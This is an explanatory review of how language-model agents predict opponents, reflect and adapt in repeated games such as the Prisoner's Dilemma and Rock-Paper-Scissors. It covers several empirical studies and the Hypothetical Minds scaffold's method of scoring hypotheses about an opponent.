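# How language-model agents model opponents, reflect and adapt in repeated games

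## What must an agent do to play the same game well many times?

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game many times, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds. Game theorists use repeated games to model ongoing dealings, such as two firms setting prices each month or two rival states setting their arms budgets. In recent years researchers have also used them to study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The games are small enough that a researcher can often work out what good play would be, but a player does well only by paying attention to the other players.

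A language model can play a repeated game given only a description of the rules, or it can play as part of an agent, which adds a scaffold of prompts, memory and program code around the model. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scaffold that makes the model write down guesses about the other player's strategy and keep the ones that predict well. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) extended this scaffold into the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, which also reviews the agent's own choices.

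### Games, strategies and equilibria

The *stage game* is the game that the players repeat. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the games below, both players move at the same time, so neither sees the other's action before choosing.

A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing actions. In a single game it may be one action (a pure strategy) or a set of probabilities over the actions (a mixed strategy). In a repeated game it has to specify what to do after every possible history. With two players and two actions each, a three-round game has 21 points at which a player might have to choose: one at the start, four after the first round and sixteen after the second. Each player therefore has about two million pure strategies. An agent cannot check them all, for itself or for its opponent.

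*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines a *best response* as a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players are doing. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Choosing a best response is difficult because a player usually does not know what the others will do. Equilibrium analysis handles this by looking for strategies that are best responses to one another, while an agent that learns about its opponent tries to find out directly what the opponent will do.

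### Four recurring games

Liu and colleagues test their agent on four games that together cover most of the situations relevant here. The tables list the row player's payoff first.

In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, even though it gives each player 2 and mutual cooperation would give each 6. Payoffs vary between experiments. Akata, Schulz and colleagues use payoffs of 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, so raw scores from the two papers are not comparable.

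The *Battle of the Sexes* is a coordination game in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Option B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, and another for both to choose B. In a third equilibrium, each player randomizes but averages only about 4.1 a round, less than either would get by giving in. Over many rounds, the players can take turns, so that each averages 8.5. People playing this game often settle on taking turns.

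*Rock-Paper-Scissors* pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third. Playing this mix guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent, so it is safe but can't win in the long run. To average more than zero, a player has to find and exploit a pattern in the opponent's moves, which makes the player's own moves predictable.

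In *Colonel Blotto*, each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. The larger force takes each field, and the player who takes more fields scores +1 while the other scores −1; an equal split of the fields scores 0. With six troops and three fields, the division (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2) and loses to (4, 0, 2). The point of including this game is its size. Three troops allow 10 divisions per player and six allow 28, so the number of possible pairings rises from 100 to 784. (Liu and colleagues give these larger figures as the number of allocations, but they count pairs.)

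### Opponents with fixed rules

Experimenters often test whether an agent can model another player by having it play against a short program, because the best response can then be calculated. The table shows the most an agent could earn over ten rounds, using the payoffs above, if it knew both the program and the number of rounds.

| Opponent | Rule | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 100, by defecting throughout |
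| Always defect | Defects in every round | 20, by defecting throughout |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | 64, by cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | 64, in the same way |
| Alternation | Switches between its two actions every round | 85 in the Battle of the Sexes, by switching in step |

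Tit-for-tat, the best known of these, won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily see what it is doing. Grim trigger does not forgive, so one defection permanently ends cooperation with it.

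The same name can refer to different programs. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, so an agent beats it by playing whatever would have beaten the agent's own previous move. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues altered tit-for-tat so that it always defects in the tenth round. The agent's best response is now to defect from the ninth round, for a total of 60. They also use an opponent called Surrender, which starts by defecting but cooperates permanently once the other player retaliates, and language models instructed to behave cooperatively or like a human. Akata and colleagues add a player that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one.

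### What repetition changes

Suppose an agent plays a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat and thinks only about the current round. It defects in round one and scores 10 points. In round two, tit-for-tat copies the defection, the agent defects again because defecting always scores more in a single round, and both get 2. The same thing happens in every remaining round, so the agent finishes with 28 points, when cooperating throughout would have scored 60.

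Against tit-for-tat, an agent loses far more by continuing to defect than by defecting once. An agent that defects in round one and then cooperates gets 10, then 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, then 6 in each of the eight remaining rounds. Its total is 58, two points fewer than if it had cooperated throughout. If it never returns to cooperation, both players keep defecting and it loses 32 points instead of two. But returning to cooperation means accepting the worst payoff in the table for one round, which only makes sense to an agent that expects its cooperation to change what the opponent does next. Liu and colleagues use this loop of mutual defection as the failure that motivates their design.

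How much a player cares about later rounds therefore matters. Game theorists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a payoff once for each round of delay. It can also stand for the chance that the game continues. Against grim trigger in a game with no fixed end, steady cooperation is worth 6/(1 − δ). Defecting now yields 10 and then 2 in every later round, which is worth 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is at least one half. The same calculation in notes from Northwestern University, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, gives the same threshold.

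A known last round complicates this. Nobody can reward or punish what happens in that round, so two rational players both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is *backward induction*, and it makes constant defection the equilibrium outcome of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. However, it depends on each player being certain that the other reasons the same way. People mostly do not play like that until the last few rounds. Tit-for-tat does not reason, and the best response to it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy against tit-for-tat gets less than half of its possible score.

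The theory gives even less guidance when the game has no fixed end. The *folk theorems* imply that if players are patient enough, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, from constant cooperation to constant defection. A player has to observe its opponent to learn which equilibrium it is in, because the rules and payoffs alone don't determine it.

### How a language model becomes a player

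Akata and colleagues used a typical procedure. A program first turns the payoff table into sentences, one for each combination of choices, stating how many points each player wins. It gives the actions neutral labels such as J and F, so that the model does not respond to loaded words like "defect". It then adds a line for each past round, recording both players' choices and scores, followed by a question about which option the model chooses. The model returns a single token, the unit of text that language models generate, and the program treats it as the move. After both players have moved, the program adds the result to the history and sends the whole text again.

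The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the game, so everything the agent learns about its opponent has to come from the text in the prompt. Liu and colleagues call such an agent a "prompted policy function", which takes the history as input and returns an action. A designer can change how the agent plays mid-game by changing the prompt, for instance by adding a guess about the opponent or a note on past mistakes, or by writing code that processes the model's answer before it becomes a move.

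### Three jobs

Playing a repeated game well involves at least three separate jobs. The agent has to predict its opponent. It also has to judge its own past choices, usually by estimating what it would have earned by acting differently. Finally, it has to change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, when the old one is doing badly. The Reflective Hypothetical Mind has a module for each of these jobs.

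An agent can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play the Battle of the Sexes against an opponent that alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, GPT-4 was right from round five onward, and from round three when it was only observing the game. But it still chose its own favourite option in every round, so the two players coordinated only half the time and GPT-4 scored 50 of a possible 85 points.

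An agent may also notice that its last five choices lost but not know why. It may improve its policy without any model of the opponent, by trying actions and repeating those that earn high rewards. Some established learning methods coordinate with other players this way.

When the opponent is also learning, changing one's policy also affects what the opponent learns. Shoham and Leyton-Brown argue that learning in such games cannot be separated from teaching. In their example, one player has an action that is better for her in any single round, but a sensible opponent's reply to it leaves her with 2 points. If she keeps playing her apparently worse action instead, she earns only 1 at first, but an opponent who learns from experience will eventually switch replies, and from then on she earns 3. She would not find this strategy by reviewing her early rounds one at a time.

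### Opponent models and theory of mind

An *opponent model* is any representation, in words, numbers or code, that predicts what another player will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes it as a function that takes part of the history and returns a prediction about the other player's next action, general type or goals. The word "opponent" comes from early work on competitive games like chess, but researchers also apply it to partners.

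*Theory of mind*, a more demanding idea, is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. A table recording that somebody plays Rock 80% of the time is an opponent model, but it involves no theory of mind. An agent uses theory of mind when it infers that a partner keeps choosing ballet because she prefers it, and that she might accept taking turns.

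In repeated games, predicting the opponent's next move is often not enough. A useful model must also predict how the opponent would react to moves the agent has not yet made. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have identical histories, and all three will cooperate in round six. An agent that predicts this still does not know whether to exploit the opponent, as it should with always-cooperate, or keep cooperating, as it should with the other two. To tell them apart, it would have to defect and observe the response, which can lower its score. Against grim trigger, this test reduces the ten-round total from 60 to 48.

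Attempts to build such models are older than language models. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. If the opponent has played C, C, D, C, D, the player assumes a 60% chance of cooperation. This works against an opponent with fixed habits, but it ignores the order of moves. If the opponent cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors, each frequency approaches a third even though every next move is certain. *Rational learning*, from the early 1990s, starts from a set of possible strategies and uses Bayes' rule to shift belief toward those that fit the observed play. Cognitive scientists later applied similar reasoning to people in *Bayesian inverse planning*, which models how humans infer someone's goals and beliefs from their actions. Cross and colleagues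 name it as an inspiration for the hypotheses that their agent writes in plain English.

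## How well do language models read an opponent without added machinery?

Designers of scaffolds, including Liu and colleagues, use a plain language model, given only the rules and the history, as the baseline for their agents. The strength of this baseline depends heavily on the model's age. Models from 2023 could often predict an opponent but made little use of the prediction. The strongest models of 2025 are better than people at finding patterns in an opponent's play, although researchers have shown this mainly in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

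### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Akata and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. They used 144 two-player, two-action games, and had every model play ten rounds against every other model and against a copy of itself. A model's score was its points as a share of what it would have earned if both players had always acted in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.99 in games where one outcome suits both players and 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

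Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as unforgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a program that defects in round one and cooperates in every later round, GPT-4 began by cooperating and then defected for the rest of the game. It did this under nearly every variation of the prompt, including new labels, new cover stories and longer games.

However, being unforgiving raises GPT-4's score against this program, which never retaliates, because each defection earns 10 points instead of 8. GPT-4 finished with 90 points out of a possible 95, and would have finished with 72 if it had returned to cooperation in round two. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether GPT-4 had understood its opponent or was simply retaliating.

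GPT-4's play against other programs suggests that it retaliates. Against a player that always cooperates, GPT-4 cooperated throughout and earned 80 points, although it could have earned 100 by defecting. A grim trigger strategy, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, would do the same, and it requires no other information about the opponent. GPT-4 also played no differently in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection, as people tend to do.

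In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 predicted that its opponent would alternate but kept choosing its own preferred option. As the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched from always choosing the first to always choosing the second and never began to alternate.

### Predicting and responding

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own play to that agent. Most tests of theory of mind in language models measure only literal theory of mind. Testing prediction is usually enough for people, because a person who knows what somebody will do normally takes it into account. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model.

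They measure literal theory of mind by the share of the opponent's moves that the model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use a form of regret. If *r\*ₜ* is the reward in round *t* from the best possible strategy against this opponent, and *rₜ* is what the agent actually received, its regret over *T* rounds is

Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

They also calculate the regret the agent would have had if it had always played the best response to its own predictions. The difference between this and the actual regret is how much the agent loses by not acting on its predictions.

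In the first experiment, the model plays 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time, which is about as easy as a repeated game can be. Always winning earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 point per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used its predictions | Actual regret per round |
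|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Against an opponent that always plays Rock, Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's moves almost perfectly but still gave up about 97 of the 100 points available. It spread its own moves roughly evenly over the three actions, which is the equilibrium strategy but makes no sense against this opponent. The chat version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this unsurprising, since such training favours making decisions over continuing a text.

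These results call for caution because the models are small or old by current standards, and because the researchers used separate prompts for predicting and for playing, so a model may have chosen its move without making a prediction. The name "functional theory of mind" is also generous. The simple learning program in the last row scores very well on the functional measure by keeping tables of past moves and rewards, without inferring anything about what the opponent believes or wants. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether an agent adapts, not how. Their measure is the more useful of the two for repeated games, but low regret is not evidence that an agent has a theory of mind in the ordinary sense.

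### Asking for the prediction first

If a model can predict its opponent's moves but does not use those predictions, an obvious remedy is to make it predict before it moves. Akata and colleagues call this *social chain-of-thought*, after chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Prompted this way, GPT-4 began alternating in round five of the Battle of the Sexes and coordinated with the alternating program in 80% of rounds, up from 50%.

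The researchers also tested the prediction step with 195 people, who played ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants knew that the other player might be a human or a machine, but all of them played GPT-4, either in its plain version or in one that predicted their move before choosing its own. In the Battle of the Sexes, people facing the version that predicted first coordinated more often and scored more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and scores did not change. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

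A larger test, from August 2026, raises doubts about why the method works. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models) and 251 people. *Mentalization* means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's own choices. One of the two tasks was the *inspection game*, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The models and people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and accounted for how its own moves would affect the employee's expectations.

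| Player | Average payoff, plain | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested | not tested |

All three models that tried predicting the employer first earned far more when they did, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the method improves reasoning about the opponent. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than a coin toss, and Gemini gained about as much as the others even though its predictions were significantly worse than a coin toss.

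The prediction step may have helped partly by leading the models to vary their actions, whether or not their predictions were any good. Without it, DeepSeek chose to work in about 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 5%, so the employer program could easily anticipate that they would shirk. With it, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds. Across all the groups in the study, including the people, those that switched actions more often earned more.

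Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to each group's moves. For Gemini with the prediction step, the best fit was a model in which the player anticipates how its own choices will influence the opponent. Gemini still guessed the opponent's next move wrong more often than right, so a player's moves can evidently fit this model even when its predictions are poor.

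### Newer models in Rock-Paper-Scissors

GPT-5 matched people in the inspection game without being told to predict anything. Unlike the other models in the study, it reasons at length before answering, so it may already make the predictions that social chain-of-thought prompting is meant to elicit. The clearest evidence on models of this generation comes from Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, started from an existing dataset in which 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing whatever beats their own last move. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to counter the next move. The researchers had four language models play the same programs under conditions as close as possible to the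 original experiment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the fixed-rule programs. The difference was largest for the second and third most complex programs, where people did little better than chance. Neither people nor any model beat the most complex one. The three models also found the patterns sooner, though over 300 rounds people ended up with similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use a long history.

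To explain these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the better ones. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the earlier rounds. They ran the search separately for people and for each language model, and from each search they picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

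Every selected program contained an opponent model, but the models differed in size. The program for people tracks how often the opponent has played Rock, Paper and Scissors. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a three-by-three table that counts how often each move follows each of the three, and the table for GPT 5.1 has a third dimension. The extra detail helps a great deal against some opponents, such as one that cycles through the three moves. Simple counts fail against that opponent, just as they do in fictitious play, but the three-by-three table soon shows that Paper always follows Rock.

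People may still respond to sequences, because the program fitted to them also keeps a running value for each of the player's own moves, given what both players did in the round before. A player can use such values to learn that Scissors tends to win after a certain outcome without ever predicting the opponent, which may be how people eventually caught up. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as descriptions of what happens inside a person or a model. They also fitted one program to the average of 411 people, and expert players might look quite different.

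Sohail and colleagues found a similar advantage for GPT-5. In their version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, players faced programs at three levels of sophistication for 40 rounds each. A level-0 program does not model the player. A level-1 program predicts the player's move and counters it, and a level-2 program accounts for the player predicting and countering its own move. People's scores fell slightly at each higher level, and DeepSeek's fell much more. GPT-5 scored more than people at every level, and its score rose with the program's level. Making DeepSeek predict its opponent's move first did not raise its overall score, but its score fell less against the harder programs.

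The comparison with people is not quite fair. The models had a written record of the last ten rounds and as much time as they needed, while people had to remember the earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. GPT-5 did outperform people, but some of its lead probably comes from having the written record.

The two studies differ on how deep this reasoning goes. None of the programs that Wang and colleagues selected, including the one for GPT 5.1, represents the opponent as modelling the player in return. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5's moves best fit a theory with several levels of such reasoning. The studies used different models and opponents, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Their methods also favour different results, because Sohail and colleagues chose among ready-made theories, some with these levels built in, while AlphaEvolve could write any program but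 was penalised for complexity. GPT-5 runs that more often seemed to reason at the right level for their opponent did not score significantly higher. For now it is safer to say that GPT-5 and GPT 5.1 exploit patterns well than that they reason about what the opponent thinks of them.

### What models write about their opponents

Another way to study opponent modelling is to ask the models for their reasons. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which language models had to write a short explanation before each move. Most tournaments also included ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. After every round, the match had a fixed probability of ending, which the prompt stated.

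This produced almost 32,000 explanations. The researchers had two other language models judge whether each explanation in a random tenth of them contained a hypothesis about the opponent. Going by the labels the judges agreed on, about 75% of the explanations from OpenAI's models contained one, as did 77% of those from Google's Gemini models.

The judges disagreed in 424 cases, about 13% of the sample, mostly because they defined opponent modelling differently. A Gemini model required an explicit claim about the opponent's strategy, such as that it seemed to be playing tit-for-tat. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had cooperated. The overall share is between about two-thirds and four-fifths, depending on which judge is right. Under the looser definition, even a player that only copied the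 opponent's last move would count as modelling the opponent if it gave that as its reason.

How often the models mentioned the opponent also explains little about how they played. OpenAI's and Google's models mentioned it about equally often but behaved very differently when matches were short. When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, the 25% chance of continuing was well below the 50% that cooperation requires even against grim trigger. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out by the third phase. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of the game ending but cooperated anyway to build trust. Gemini adjusted sensibly, but to a number in the prompt rather than to anything it had learned about an opponent.

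Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the written reasoning is part of how the models decide. That is plausible, especially since Gemini's explanations mentioned the length of the game most often where it mattered most. But the evidence is correlational, and a model that writes a reason and a move in the same answer will tend to make them match. A stronger test would be to change the explanation and see whether the move changes too.

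The tournaments also included a simple program that explicitly models its opponents. It assigns a probability to each of four strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect), updates these after every move and plays the best response to the likeliest one. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, the program grew from 2 copies to 7 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini grew to 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 2. Two of the program's four strategies were present among its opponents, which must have helped. But the program also tied for first with Gemini in a tournament against only language models and a random player. The researchers ran each tournament once, so small differences in the number of copies are weak evidence.

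### Could the models be recalling the answers?

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors are among the most written-about games, so a model might play them well by recalling the right strategies from its training text rather than working them out. Akata and colleagues replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but this only partly solves the problem because a model can still recognise the payoffs.

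Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall can't explain their results. The matches ended at random, some opponents moved at random, and no literature existed on how to play against other language models. The models also had distinct styles, even though all of them had presumably been trained on text about tit-for-tat. These are reasonable arguments against the models reproducing a complete memorised solution, but they don't rule out a memorised rule of thumb. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when it no longer made sense, which looks very much like following one.

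Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral on familiar games with altered labels, altered payoffs or both. A model that understands the game should adjust to new payoffs and ignore new labels.

One version kept the labels of the Prisoner's Dilemma but replaced its payoffs with those of the Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

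| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a player can expect to score more in a single round by cooperating if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in three. Over 16 rounds, two players who always cooperate get 96 points each, and two who always defect get 32 each.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always reached 96 points when playing copies of themselves. This doesn't show that they adjusted to the new game, because they had also cooperated in every round of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and a habit of cooperating would give the same result. DeepSeek R1 mostly defected in the ordinary game and often continued to defect in the new one, with average scores between about 32 and 58. This is consistent with seeing the familiar labels and playing the familiar game, although it might also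 have been cautious. The best evidence of real adjustment comes from Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning. With the plainest prompt, it went from mutual defection in every round to an average of 68 points, but it played only five games and its scores varied widely.

The tests with new labels are harder to interpret. Georgousis and colleagues report that stronger models were stable when "cooperate" and "defect" became "stag" and "hare" with the payoffs unchanged. But their published scores for this version include many averages of 96 for models playing copies of themselves, and two players can't both average more than 64 under the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The scores seem to come from games with Stag Hunt payoffs, so they can't show whether changing only the labels affects play. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, swapping which move beats which slowed the weaker models and had little effect on the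 better Claude models.

Models had more trouble when the payoffs in Rock-Paper-Scissors were changed to triple the stakes whenever Rock meets Paper. The equilibrium is then to play Scissors three-fifths of the time and the other two moves one-fifth each, because Scissors avoids the tripled stakes. Many models still played each move about a third of the time. An opponent could exploit this by always playing Paper, which would earn an average of two-thirds of a point per round. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that models were recalling the textbook strategy.

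Recall is a much weaker explanation for the results against pattern-playing programs. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the prompt did not reveal which of the 15 programs the model was facing, and the stronger models' win rates rose as evidence built up during the game. A model may well have learned in training what sorts of patterns such programs tend to follow, but it still has to use the history to identify the one it is facing.

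## How does an agent form and test hypotheses about its opponent?

A language model on its own keeps no record of the patterns it finds in its opponent's moves, so it rereads the history each round and may reach a different conclusion. The Hypothetical Minds agent stores its hypotheses between rounds, along with a score for how well each has predicted the opponent. Cross and colleagues presented the design at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Researchers still compare their agents with it, as *EpiAgent* (2026) does in bargaining and in Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker.

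### The original setting

Cross and colleagues built the agent for Melting Pot, a set of small video-game worlds for testing how agents deal with other players. In one of them, Running With Scissors, two players walk around a grid collecting yellow, purple and blue items, which stand for Rock, Paper and Scissors. When one player hits the other with a beam, the game compares their inventories and awards or deducts points according to the share of each colour. If the agent holds one rock, five papers and one scissors, and the opponent holds one rock, one paper and five scissors, the agent loses about 3.3 points and the opponent gains the same amount.

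This is harder than ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors because the agent sees only a few squares around itself and never sees the opponent's inventory. After a duel, it has to work out the opponent's move from what it held itself and the reward it got. Much of the scaffold handles these difficulties and is unnecessary for an agent that can see its opponent's moves.

### From observation to action

A program first turns the picture of the grid into text that lists the coordinates of each visible object. The agent's memory then stores where and when the agent last saw each item, since another player may have taken it in the meantime. The memory also keeps a log of what the agent held in each duel and what reward it received. This log goes to the Theory of Mind module, which models the opponent.

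The module runs after every duel, in five steps:

1. The language model estimates what the opponent played. If the agent held mostly paper and lost heavily, the opponent probably held mostly scissors.
2. The program checks this estimate against what each hypothesis predicted before the duel, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's value.
3. If no hypothesis has reached the threshold, the model writes a new one. Its prompt contains the history of duels with this opponent and the best earlier hypotheses (up to five by default), as long as their values are above zero.
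4. The model predicts the opponent's next inventory under the newest hypothesis and, separately, under each of the best earlier ones. If a hypothesis has reached the threshold, the model makes a prediction under that one only.
5. The model chooses an inventory that would beat the predicted one. In the two-player game it does this in the same answer as the prediction.

The agent's high-level plan is to collect the chosen inventory, for instance five purple items. The Subgoal module calls the language model again to break this plan into a few commands, such as moving to a certain square or firing at the opponent. An ordinary program called the action planner then converts these commands into single steps and turns without the language model, using a standard path-finding algorithm.

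Cross and colleagues call the use of earlier hypotheses in step 3 *refinement*. The model can improve an earlier hypothesis or repeat one that already fits well.

The first step is a weak point because the agent tests its hypotheses against the language model's estimate of what happened. If the agent held mostly paper and its reward was close to zero, the opponent may have held mostly paper too, or equal amounts of rock and scissors. A wrong estimate can raise the value of a wrong hypothesis. In Melting Pot's cooking game, where the agent models a partner, code records what the partner did. But the predictions are free text, such as that the partner will put tomatoes in a certain pot, so the agent calls the language model again to judge whether they came true.

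Both problems disappear when the moves are visible and few. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, adapted the agent to 300 rounds of ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors. They removed the subgoals and the action planner, and the memory just records both players' moves and the rewards. The agent still writes hypotheses, predicts under each, scores them and refines the best. One of its hypotheses was that the opponent was "cycling through paper, rock, and scissors, with occasional deviations towards scissors". The model still has to turn this hypothesis into one predicted move per round, so it can score low even though it allows for deviations.

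### Scoring a hypothesis

After each round, the program updates the value *V* of every hypothesis that made a prediction:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is +1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and *α*, the learning rate, is 0.3. The rule comes from the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn to expect a reward. Each update moves the value 30% of the way toward the latest result, so the latest result makes up 30% of the value, the one before it 21%, and the one before that about 15%.

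When a hypothesis's value reaches 0.7, the agent treats the hypothesis as validated and uses it to plan. The table shows how the value rises from 0 to 0.7 if the hypothesis is always right.

| Correct predictions in a row | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.832 |

After *n* correct predictions in a row, a new hypothesis has a value of 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so it needs four to reach the threshold. In the follow-up, Cross and colleagues write that a hypothesis typically reaches the threshold after three. That can't be right for a new hypothesis if values start at 0, as they state in one of the original prompts, because three are enough only when the value is already about 0.13 or higher. For example, a hypothesis that has been right three times and then wrong once has a value of 0.16, and three more correct predictions raise it to 0.71.

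A single wrong prediction always takes a hypothesis below the threshold, because even a value of 1, the maximum, would fall to 0.4.

| Record before the miss | Value before | Value after | Correct predictions needed to reach 0.7 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct | 0.76 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 10 correct | 0.97 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Perfect over a very long run | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2 |

A hypothesis can recover from a wrong prediction within two rounds only if it has first made at least twelve correct predictions in a row. A ten-round game is too short for that, so recovery always takes at least three rounds.

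Cross and colleagues give recent predictions more weight so that the agent quickly notices when an opponent changes strategy. But this weighting can also make the agent set aside a good hypothesis after one unusual move. If a hypothesis is right with probability *p*, its long-run average value is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An average of 0.7 therefore corresponds to 85% accuracy, the figure given in the follow-up. However, the value fluctuates around this average. If a hypothesis's errors are independent of one another, its value is at or above the threshold in only about 60% of rounds at 85% accuracy, and in about 74% at 90% accuracy.

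The opponents in the follow-up obeyed their rule 90% of the time, so even the correct hypothesis would have been below the threshold in about a quarter of rounds. In those rounds the agent defaults to planning with its newest hypothesis, even if an older one has a much higher value. Cross and colleagues reason that the newest hypothesis draws on the most information, but note that their code can use the highest-valued one instead. That seems the better choice when a hypothesis with a long record has just made one wrong prediction. The default does less harm if the model follows its instruction to repeat a hypothesis that already fits well.

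### The Bayesian reading

Cross and colleagues describe the module as an approximation of Bayesian inference in natural language. In their notation, *τ* is the opponent's observed behaviour and the best hypothesis *h\** is

*h\** = arg max *p*(*h* | *τ*) = arg max *p*(*τ* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*τ*)

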